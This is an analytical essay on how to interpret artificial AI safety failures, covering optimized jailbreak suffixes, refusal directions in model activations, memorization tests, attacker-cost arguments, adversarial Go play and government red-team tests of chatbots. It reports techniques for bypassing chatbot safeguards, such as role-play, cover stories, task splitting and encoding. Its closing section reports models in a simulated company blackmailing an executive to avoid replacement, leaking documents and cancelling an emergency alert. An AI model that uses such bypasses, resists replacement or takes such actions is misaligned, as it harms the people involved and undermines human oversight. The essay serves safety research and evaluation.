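### Experiments that show what can happen

Psychologists have argued about artificial experiments for decades, usually over external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the laboratory. Douglas Mook gave the classic reply in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He argued that many experiments should not be criticized for being unlike ordinary life, because they are not meant to predict everyday behaviour. Researchers may use an artificial setting to test a theory's prediction about that setting, or to show "what can occur, even if it rarely does".

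The best defence of treating an unrealistic failure as an existence proof is that one counterexample can disprove a general claim. If a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous requests however they are worded, one suffix that gets the model to comply is enough to disprove it.

However, how much an existence proof matters depends on the claim it refutes. If the sampling software can pick any token, every possible answer has some probability, so it is trivially true that a model can produce a harmful one. The gibberish suffixes showed more than this, because they made compliance likely enough for anyone to observe. A careful report of such a failure would give the input, the probability that it elicits the failure, and the effort needed to find the input.

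Mook's argument doesn't help someone who wants to predict events outside the laboratory. *The Criteria of Sound Research*, a guide from the textbook publisher W. W. Norton, says external validity is critical when a study is meant to bear directly on the outside world. For example, a study of whether violent television makes children aggressive should use programmes like the ones children watch. The guide contrasts this with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an authority figure ordered participants to harm another person. Few people ever face such an order, but the experiments helped explain why people have obeyed similar ones.

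The blackmail test could be useful in the way Milgram's experiments were, if it identified a cause that also operates in other situations. But a company couldn't use it to estimate how many of its agents will blackmail someone next year. If a tester answers critics by saying that the experiment only shows what can happen, they have no grounds for using the same result to predict how often it will happen.

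Researchers can test whether a result from an artificial setting carries over to other settings. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article on laboratory studies of aggression, makes this point and argues that the meaning participants give to a situation matters more than how lifelike it looks. Mitchell (2012) lists field studies among the usual ways to answer doubts about artificial experiments. For language models, the equivalent is to check whether models that fail the artificial test also misbehave more often in ordinary work.

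## Whether an optimized string reveals a latent disposition

When a gibberish suffix makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, the suffix may have revealed a tendency that safety training had only hidden. Alternatively, the program that searched for the suffix may have tried so many strings that one was bound to work. Choosing between these explanations requires a definition of a disposition, a problem philosophers studied using examples such as glasses and concrete blocks long before anyone applied it to language models.

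### What makes something fragile

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes to Ryle, Goodman and Quine, its fragility just means that it would break if struck. A problem for this analysis is that a fragile glass wrapped in enough packing material would survive the blow. Philosophers say that the packing masks the fragility. Conversely, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates styrofoam and tears up any dish he hears struck. His presence makes the dish mimic fragility.

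Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, raised a further difficulty they called the problem of Achilles' heels. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, recounts their example of a concrete block that withstands heavy blows but has one weak spot. If it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. Nobody would call the block fragile. Manley and Wasserman concluded that an object has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. The block breaks in only one of the ways a person could drop it, whereas a fragile glass breaks in many. Their account also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another.

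Vetter noticed a gap in this account. Imagine an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however someone drops it. It is obviously fragile, but no type of drop is certain to break it. Her solution is to count individual outcomes instead of types of drop. This suits language models, since their answers are partly random. Take a stated class of situations, give each input x in it a weight w(x) so that the weights add up to 1, and let q(x) be its elicitation probability, as before. Then

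strength of the disposition = Σ w(x) q(x)

This resembles the formula for expected failures, but the weights don't have to be frequencies, since a vase in a locked museum cabinet is fragile even though nobody will ever drop it. The weights are meant to reflect factors such as how close a case is to actual conditions, so a failure on an ordinary rewording of a request should count for more than a failure on the same request followed by 20 unrelated tokens. Setting the weights is the hard part, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious objection to the whole approach.

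The choice of class matters just as much. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Even if 10⁶⁰ of them made a model answer a request for bomb-making instructions, only one string in 10³⁰ would work. The model therefore has practically no disposition to comply if the class is "this request followed by any 20 tokens", with all strings weighted equally, and a suffix that works is an Achilles' heel. But the disposition is very strong if the class is "this request from someone who has already found a working suffix by search". Both statements are true of the same model, so saying that a model is disposed to help with bombs means little without saying in which situations.

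### A table with one bad entry

A small share of failures could still come from a weakness that runs through the whole model. To see what this would involve, we can imagine a program that only looks up each input in an enormous table and prints the answer stored there. The table has a refusal for every dangerous request except one, which ends in a particular string of nonsense and is stored with instructions for a bomb. A thorough enough search would find that request.

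On that one input, the table behaves exactly like a chatbot that has failed because of a suffix. The failure proves that the table contains the instructions, but it isn't evidence of how the table responds to any other input, because the entries are independent of each other. The same result can therefore be excellent evidence of what a system has stored without showing how it tends to behave.

A language model uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every input, and it has far fewer parameters than possible inputs. A failure on one input therefore probably involves parts of the model that also operate on other inputs, but one failure doesn't show which parts, or how many inputs they affect. Testers can find out more by changing the string slightly, adding it to other requests, trying it on other models or examining the model's internal computations. Cherepanova and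 Zou's nonsense prompts usually stopped working when a token was removed, as would be expected if each failure were confined to one exact input. Zou and colleagues' suffixes, however, worked on many different requests, so their effect was not confined in this way.

### The argument that the search put it there

The case for discounting optimized strings usually has this form:

1. The behaviour appears only when a program searches for an input that produces it.
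2. With enough search, a program can make a model produce almost any output.
3. So the output reflects the search and not the model.

On this view, the search program makes a model look disposed to fail when it isn't, just as the man who hates styrofoam makes a sturdy object look fragile by breaking it.

The opening premise is too strong for some models. Angell and colleagues got harmful answers just by repeating plain requests, so in such cases a suffix greatly raises a probability that was already measurable. The premise is more plausible for a long, specific sentence that the model would practically never write without the suffix.

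Theoretical work supports the claim that search can produce almost anything. Wolf and colleagues argued in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can make any behaviour likely if the model has some chance of showing it. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that its search could elicit any output, including text the model had never seen.

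Search is much less powerful when the prompt has to be short. Cherepanova and Zou limited their search to prompts of 20 tokens. For target sentences of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B, two small open models. For targets longer than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% on Vicuna and 10% on Llama 2. When the target was a string of random tokens, the success rate was under 3%. Allowing 30 tokens instead of 20 raised the rate for Wikipedia sentences on the Llama model from 40% to 67%. These experiments are from 2024 and the models are long outdated, but the results suggest that a search can force nearly any output if the prompt can be as long as necessary, while a short prompt mostly produces outputs that training has already made fairly likely. This would reconcile the two sets of findings.

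Success also varies from model to model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the original suffix search was ineffective on both of the models it studied, so its experiments used suffixes from an existing collection. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search, run separately for each request, got harmful answers to 28–36% of requests from three Llama 2 models and to about 80% or more from two Qwen models. Without an attack, the Llama models answered at most 0.5% of the requests and the two Qwen models answered 7% and 9.5%. The models that failed more often under search therefore also failed more often without it. Two model families are too few to establish a rule, and the Llama models had the advantage of a system prompt with safety guidelines. But the search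 method was the same for both families, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow for every part of the output, because it depends on which text the search targeted. Cherepanova and Zou's program targeted a complete sentence, so when it got a model to write a threat, the researchers had supplied the threat and the model had contributed little. Zou and colleagues' program targeted only an opening in which the model agreed to help, not the instructions that followed.

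The suffix could have contained very little of those instructions. Each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most about 15 bits of information, so a 20-token suffix carries at most about 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of plain text. A page of correct chemistry is much longer than that, so most of it has to come from the model. The argument can therefore explain why the model complied, but not how it produced correct chemistry.

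### Why a string might work on several models

Zou and colleagues' suffixes also worked on commercial models. This was the most impressive early evidence that the suffixes exploited something more general than an accident in one model, because the results of a search that exploited only such an accident should be useless against others.

Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation of this kind for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that pixel changes that look like noise to people can be real statistical patterns that help predict what is in a picture. To test this, they altered pictures so that a classifier mistook them for something else, then gave each picture the mistaken label, so a dog altered to register as a cat was labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled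 photographs, even though nearly every training label looked wrong to a person. The changes must therefore have carried real information about the labelled categories. Networks trained on similar pictures would learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why a change computed for one network often fools another.

There are hints of something similar in text. Many of the prompts that Cherepanova and Zou's program found for sentences from Wikipedia contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in the sentences. Some of the prompts for news headlines contained "news" or "title". The program seems to have used associations the models had learned between such sentences and their sources. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens in a prompt came from the target sentence, and prompts that shared more tokens with their targets were not significantly more successful.

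Transfer between chatbots may also have a less interesting cause, which Zou and colleagues mentioned as a caveat: the models are related. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues, citing Meade and colleagues, described the transfer of such prompts from open to closed models as unclear. Transfer still counts against the idea that a suffix is like one bad entry in a table, but it may reflect what related models have in common more than a property of language models in general.

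### Text the model must already hold

The most precise reply to the discounting argument concerns stored information. Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted a test of whether a model has memorized a passage, which matters in disputes over copyright. Their measure, the adversarial compression ratio, is

ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly

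Schwarzschild and colleagues count a passage from the training data as memorized if the model can be made to produce it with a prompt that has fewer tokens than the passage, so that the ratio of passage length to prompt length is above 1. To find a short prompt, their program starts with five random tokens and searches for replacements that produce the passage. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it adds five. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

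Suppose a six-token prompt elicits a 24-token quotation, a ratio of 4. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10²⁷ six-token prompts and 10¹⁰⁸ possible 24-token passages. If the model always chooses the most likely next token, each prompt leads to only one passage. Six-token prompts can therefore elicit at most one in 10⁸¹ of the possible passages, however long the search runs. If the researchers chose the quotation in advance and a six-token prompt still elicits it, something in the model must have favoured it.

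In one of their examples, the researchers instructed Llama 2 7B to give a famous quote and added two optimized tokens, "Iron" and "imper". The model produced the 16-word quotation they wanted, which begins with "Imperfection". The instruction helped, and the second token hints at the first word, but the instruction would suit any famous quotation and the tokens contain almost nothing of the other 15 words. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the model not to give famous quotes, it refused. Another search then found a few tokens that made it produce the quotation again. In the philosophers' terms, the system prompt had masked a disposition without removing it.

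Schwarzschild and colleagues checked that their test didn't succeed on everything, using the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had ratios above 1 for 47% of a set of famous quotations. They never got a ratio above 1 for strings of random tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training.

This evidence is weaker than it looked in 2024. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama 2 13B in which optimized prompts passed the same test for a passage from the training data and for one written after training ended. The prompts were 14 and 22 tokens long and often contained words from the passages. The researchers had changed the released code, and they counted a success when the average probability per token (a geometric mean) was above 0.9. Sampling every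 token would reproduce a 30-token passage that barely met this standard in full about 4% of the time. Still, the model can't have memorized a text that didn't exist during its training, so a ratio slightly above 1 doesn't prove memorization.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found problems with their own test. It is supposed to detect exact wording, but 11% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of the famous quotations also passed. A short prompt to count from 1 to 1,000 also produces a very long output, but this demonstrates a general skill. One remedy they discuss is to require a higher ratio than an ordinary text-compression program achieves, which far fewer passages do. A ratio of 4 or 6 is therefore much better evidence of stored text than a ratio of 1.1.

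The clearest evidence about stored knowledge comes from models trained to forget something. Researchers had trained a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, and it no longer answered ordinary questions about them correctly. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it could still answer correctly when they asked in Russian. They also optimized prompts to make the model begin its answer agreeably. With these prompts, the original model answered 57% of the questions correctly, and the version trained to forget the books answered 50%. The search for these prompts used no information about the right answers, so it can't have supplied them.

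Cherepanova and Zou tested a model altered by the same method, but their program searched for strings that would elicit complete sentences about the books. It succeeded 66% of the time on the original model and 36% on the altered one. The alteration made the sentences harder to elicit but didn't remove the information. When the knowledge is dangerous, the most useful thing an optimized string can reveal is that the model still has it. If a developer claims that a model doesn't know how to make a certain weapon, the objection that nobody types gibberish doesn't support that claim.

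### The signal that a suffix suppresses

A model may contain the information needed to build a bomb and still firmly refuse to provide it. To find out how firm such refusals are, researchers have examined what happens inside a model when an optimized suffix gets it to comply.

Arditi and colleagues first looked for the difference between requests that models refuse and requests that they accept. As a model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result was a "direction", a pattern that can be present in the activations to varying degrees. They computed many directions, from different layers and token positions, and kept the one that affected refusals most.

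In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A Gemma model that had listed the health benefits of yoga now refused to, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Refusal didn't always depend on the direction alone. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when the system prompt contained its usual safety instructions.

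They then examined one optimized gibberish suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. The refusal signal was strong for the requests alone and with random tokens, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of a harmless request. Attention heads are components that draw information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally concentrated on the request, but their attention shifted to the suffix when it was present.

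This fits a masked disposition better than a mimicked one. The model could answer and was generally inclined to follow instructions, but the refusal signal kept it from doing so. The suffix seems to have removed that restraint. The refusal signal remained strong after random tokens, so not just any nonsense confuses the model in this way.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that one model and one suffix can't give a full account, and later research supports some of their findings and complicates others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found the same diversion of attention in the few tokens just before the model's answer begins. The suffixes that worked on the most requests diverted attention most strongly. Encouraging this diversion during the search produced suffixes that worked on more requests, and suppressing it inside the model made the attack less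 successful with little loss of the model's usefulness. Because both interventions had the expected results, the evidence goes beyond correlation.

The idea that refusal depends on a single direction has held up less well. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reviews research from 2025 on this point. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusal from one for harmfulness, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed its refusal. Earlier, Arditi and colleagues had found that suffixes made their refusal signal collapse, but noted that another group had found the representation of harmfulness almost unchanged. These results could both be right if the two groups were measuring different things.

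If so, a successful suffix shows that recognizing harm and refusing to help are loosely connected, and that a few tokens in the right place can disconnect them. It doesn't show that the model failed to understand the request. Refusals are shallow in that sense, and unlike the table's one bad entry, this weakness affects many requests. Random tokens rarely trigger it, so a successful suffix doesn't show that ordinary users will encounter it. But anything else that draws attention away from the request could have a similar effect, and evaluators who know the mechanism could look for such cases in ordinary text.

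### Behaviour nobody asked for

None of this reveals much about what a model would do on its own. After a suffix has suppressed the refusal signal, the model treats a harmful request much like a harmless one and does what the user wants. A model that would never mention explosives unless asked could respond to the suffix in the same way as one that would bring them up in a conversation about gardening, so the result may not show which kind of model was tested.

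Researchers could instead search for a string that makes the model produce a specific example of misconduct, such as a sentence in which an agent threatens an engineer. Success would still be weak evidence of a latent disposition, because the researchers would have chosen the threat as the target. The evidence would be stronger if the search targeted something neutral and the model added the threat, or if the same search took much less effort on one model than on an otherwise similar one.

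Research on memorization can measure the gap between what a model can be made to do and what it does unasked. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares how often models reproduce training text in non-adversarial settings (f₁) with how often they do so when given the beginning of a training document (f₂). The propensity score is f₁ / (f₁ + f₂). A model that copies 1% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second scores 0.1, while one that copies equally often in both scores 0.5.

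The study also shows how a single rate can mislead. In one of its measurements, about 1.3% of the answers from OLMo 3, an open model, contained long passages copied from training data. These answers came from only 1.8% of the prompts, which led to copying about seven times out of ten. On the other prompts, the model did not copy in any of ten attempts. A reader who saw only the average could conclude that the model had a slight tendency to copy on every prompt, and miss the few prompts where it copied most of the time.

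## Whether anyone will supply the input

Only 1.8% of prompts made OLMo 3 copy its training data, but a person who wanted the data would send only those prompts. Security researchers reason this way about most systems, because an input's rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection when an attacker chooses what to send.

### The attacker's argument

For a chatbot, the argument runs as follows:

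1. Someone wants an output that the model is supposed to withhold.
2. That person can send the model any text.
3. Some text produces the output, and finding it costs less than the output is worth to them.
4. They will therefore get the output, however rare that text is in ordinary use.

The second premise is true of any public chatbot. Zou and colleagues made the third premise plausible by showing that their suffixes worked on commercial models. In the expected-failures formula, the attacker decides how often the input occurs.

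However, the conclusion is only that the attacker will get the output. Treating gibberish suffixes as a serious risk in their own right also requires assuming that attackers would choose them over something easier. Suppose that persuading a model with a made-up story takes four hours and finding a suffix takes 40. If the developer blocks every suffix, the attacker still needs only four hours. If the developer blocks the stories instead, the attacker needs 40 hours and suffixes become the main concern. The risk from suffixes therefore depends on which other attacks work, and it can grow as developers block the easier ones. Later attacks may also take less effort, because once one person has found a suffix, others can reuse it without repeating the search.

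### Knocking over the stop sign

Researchers studying image classifiers had this dispute first. After 2013, dozens of papers proposed defences against tiny pixel changes, often on the grounds that the defences would make real systems more secure. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked who would carry out such an attack. The group, which included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start the field, sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit and looked for a believable example of each.

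| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person could detect | None they found compelling |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that a person would not find suspicious | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
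| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Most of the defence papers assumed something close to the first row. A common example was a stop sign altered subtly to make a self-driving car miss it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Strong wind also knocks signs over. A car that copes safely with missing signs would also cope with most altered ones.

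They therefore demanded that researchers who claim to study security give at least one realistic example in which an attacker faces the restrictions the researchers assume. They also wanted researchers to ask whether a motivated attacker would prefer the method under study to one that involves no machine learning.

Gibberish suffixes fit a plausible attacker better than tiny pixel changes do. A person who wants bomb-making instructions from a chatbot only has to keep the request intact, just as a spammer only has to keep the sales pitch intact. The suffix can look strange because no human is checking the input. It is harder to show that the attacker would need a suffix, because a made-up story may get the same instructions more easily.

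Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar case from industry experience in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). (A search program uses a gradient to find which small changes to an input would help most.) One case study examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Attackers whose pages got past an image-based detector had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that researchers should consider what an attack costs as well as whether it works.

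This is good evidence about what attackers do when simple tricks succeed, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if those tricks stopped working, since attackers have little reason to use a difficult method while an easy one is available.

### Attacks without limits

Language models make it harder to say which attacks should count. In the image research, a change had to leave a cat looking like a cat, because a model that answers "dog" after the cat has been turned into a dog hasn't made a mistake. Researchers therefore agreed on a maximum size for the change, which was artificial but let them compare results. Instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so there is no comparable limit on prompts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has consequently moved from well-defined problems it couldn't solve to vague ones that are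 even harder. They note that if every input that leads to harmful text counted as an attack, asking a model to repeat harmful text the user had just typed would count too.

Rando and colleagues also dispute that automated search finds the worst cases for language models. It did find them for image models, where a program can adjust each pixel slightly and measure the effect. Text changes in whole tokens, and no formula defines "harmful", so programs pursue a substitute goal, such as getting the model to begin its reply agreeably. According to Rando and colleagues, these programs often do little better than random search, and human experts still find stronger attacks by hand.

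To address this, they propose that researchers say why they are studying an attack. One good reason is to expose a vulnerability that could do harm now, and another is to understand how models fail. The experiments on attention and refusal help with that understanding, so they are valuable even if no criminal ever uses a suffix. But it is a mistake to defend a paper as science and then cite it as evidence that criminals will use the attack.

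Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average. But they see little progress against the worst attacks, and they say that poor tests make any progress hard to measure.

### Putting a number on unnatural text

To supply the missing limit, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) proposed in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safety training) should count only if its text is close enough to text that people write. They measured this with statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens.

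Their program counted pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability that token b follows token a is

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

The program adds one to the count of every pair, so that a pair it has never seen gets a very low probability instead of zero. It then slides a window of eight tokens along the input. Each window contains seven pairs, and its score, called perplexity, is

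perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A higher score means less predictable text. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. An input breaks the rule if any of its windows scores above the limit.

That limit is generous. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100, and a pair that never occurs in the data has a probability of about 1 in a million. A window with four unseen pairs and three ordinary ones scores about 19,000 and passes, while one with five unseen pairs and two ordinary ones scores about 72,000 and fails. So a string that makes no sense as a whole can still pass if enough of its neighbouring tokens go together. The score is also based on published text, which may differ a lot from what people type into a chatbot.

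The limit blocked most gibberish from the standard search programs, so Boreiko and colleagues changed the programs to look only for strings that would pass. In tests on ten small open models, Zou and colleagues' method succeeded on 28% of requests without the limit and 24% with it. Another method tries random replacements and places the request inside a hand-written template. Its success rate fell from 89% to 82% with the limit, and only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B.

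These strings were strange mostly because the program was allowed to use any token. When the researchers prohibited the strangest combinations, the search usually found a more ordinary string that also worked. A slightly different search might therefore have produced the same failure without gibberish, so it is risky to discount a failure because its input looks like gibberish.

The searches also did much better than having another language model rewrite the request in fluent English, which succeeded 13% of the time. This does not contradict Rando and colleagues, who compared programs with human experts, because Boreiko and colleagues did not test human experts. The template may also account for some of the most successful method's success rate. The models tested were small and are now outdated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

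### What people use to get past safeguards

AI companies publish reports on users they have caught misusing their models. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's threat intelligence staff described state-backed hackers who tried to bypass the safeguards of its Gemini models. The hackers reworded or repeated their requests, or copied public jailbreaks, rather than designing prompts for the purpose, and these attempts failed.

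Other attackers succeeded with a cover story. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The operators divided the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. OpenAI had similarly reported in October 2025 that users asked for innocent-looking pieces of code after their direct requests for malicious software failed.

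These accounts cover only the people the companies noticed and chose to write about, so a clever attacker may have been missed. But a monitoring program can spot a string of gibberish more easily than a plausible lie, so the absence of gibberish from these cases is at least some evidence that attackers seldom use it.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried the easy methods itself on the four most widely used chatbots, without telling their developers. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. The requests triggered safeguards in all four, such as refusals, but in under 12 hours each chatbot also provided information that could be used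 in an attack.

GAO called its methods "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" and withheld the prompts. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the general types as role-play, disguising a harmful request as a legitimate one, approaching it through small innocent steps, and encoding it. An encoded request looks like nonsense to a person, but it has an ordinary meaning and can be written without a search program. So some of the easy methods would fail a test of whether the input looks natural.

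Rando and colleagues observe that people without expertise struggle to judge whether a model's bomb instructions would work. GAO dealt with this by consulting experts, who confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

The tests do not show how much the chatbots would help a terrorist. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, and said the chatbots contributed by turning it into a plan within hours. But it didn't compare them with an ordinary web search, an omission Anthropic criticised, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The plans also contained mistakes, including a wrong date for the targeted event. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped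 Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators put the plans together partly from outside sources and their own experience. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the companies.

OpenAI has since sent the requests behind 325 of the answers to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified that result, and replaying old requests can't show what a person would get by adapting to the new model's refusals.

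In spring 2026, people without a search program could get past the safeguards of all four chatbots in less than a day. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that other testers, who posed as teenagers planning attacks, got help from eight of ten chatbots. An attacker therefore had little reason to use gibberish suffixes. This supports Gilmer's and Apruzzese's view of attackers, but it isn't reassuring about the models, because they produced harmful output without the suffixes.

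### Failures dismissed as unrealistic

Security testers were told their results were unrealistic long before anyone tested a chatbot. In 2018, GAO reviewed five years of tests in which Pentagon staff tried to hack American weapons under development. According to Foreign Policy's *Many U.S. Weapons Systems Are Vulnerable to Cyberattack* (2018), testers routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all of them, while officials believed the systems were secure and discounted some results as "unrealistic". In one case, testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The officials may have been thinking of more elaborate attacks, but they clearly didn't base their confidence on how hard the systems were to break into.

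A better-documented example comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a free Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself and can beat any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies when planning moves. Like a suffix search, this training optimized an input against one particular system.

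The first successful adversary beat KataGo with play that looked absurd. It secured a small corner of the board and left a few hopeless stones scattered around the area KataGo controlled. KataGo evaluated the position as won and passed, and the adversary also passed, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules commonly used for computer Go, the hopeless stones still counted, so KataGo lost. Many Go players objected that the researchers had found a quirk in the scoring, since two humans would have removed those stones and declared KataGo the winner.

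Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, this time by capturing stones that any player would agree were lost. It led KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

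Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned to use the method himself. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The method also worked on other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developer and the researchers tried to repair the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on hand-built positions containing the trap, the second trained it against a series of new adversaries, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

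The players who complained about the scoring were right that the first attack relied on a technicality, but that did not mean KataGo had no serious weakness of its own. The same search later produced a method that a person could use. Senseless play was also a bad reason to expect a failure to stay in the laboratory. Still, this is one case, and it became famous because the failure proved usable, so we can't estimate from it what proportion of strange failures are usable.

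### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

KataGo's opponent in a game of Go always wants it to lose, but most people who use a chatbot want it to work. The Go result is therefore evidence about attackers, but it provides little evidence about accidents or the office blackmail scenario.

Pelrine could learn the ring as a general idea and adapt it to KataGo's moves. A person can't learn a gibberish suffix this way. People can share the suffix more easily than a Go strategy, but a copied string may stop working as soon as the developer blocks it or changes the model.

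The failures also differ in kind. The adversary exploited a gap in KataGo's ability to judge positions, whereas a suffix only gets a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Fixing one may not teach developers much about fixing the other. Still, it is discouraging that KataGo remained so hard to defend, even though it had a single well-defined task and far more skill than its attackers.

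KataGo's adversary also trained over a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and nobody intervened. A company that runs a chatbot, by contrast, can filter inputs and outputs, update the model, and close the accounts of people who keep asking about bombs, but these measures have to work in time. In the GAO tests, according to IBTimes UK, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended.

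## The blackmail experiment and the objection that it was contrived

The office blackmail scenario involves no attacker, so its importance doesn't depend on what an attacker would bother to send. Critics object instead that the researchers left the model almost no alternative to blackmail. In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, University College London and two other research organisations followed the system card's test with a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers.

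### Inside the simulated company

Each model worked for a fictional company, with a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness and the ability to read and send email. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the emails revealed the company's plan to adopt a "global perspective", which conflicted with that mission. As in the system card's version, the company was also about to replace the model, and the executive in charge, here called Kyle, was hiding an affair. Other details discouraged gentler responses. The people who could stop the replacement were unavailable, and the model received information that writing to them would not change their minds.

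A response counted as blackmail only if Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged it an attempt at blackmail and a simple program found the right email address and threatening words in it. All 16 models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The count may have missed some harmful acts, because models sometimes exposed the affair instead of threatening to. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Lynch's account of Claude writing to Kyle's wife and Gemini sending the evidence to every employee.

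The main results leave out two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The press report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* quotes Anthropic's explanation that they "frequently misunderstood the prompt scenario".

In a second scenario, the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor. In a third, an executive's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert. According to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, the model had this power so that it could handle events such as drills, and its prompt prohibited misuse. Most models cancelled the alert anyway. The programmer Simon Willison reports that only three did so in fewer than half of their runs: Claude Sonnet 4 (22%), GPT-4.5 Preview (7%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0%).

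### Removing the threat and the conflict

The researchers then varied the scenario to find out what had caused the blackmail. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Either factor alone was enough, according to Lynch. When the new model had the same goals as the old one, so that the mission was safe, blackmail became less common but still occurred. eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* reports that telling the models not to blackmail anyone also reduced the rate, but not to zero. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test.

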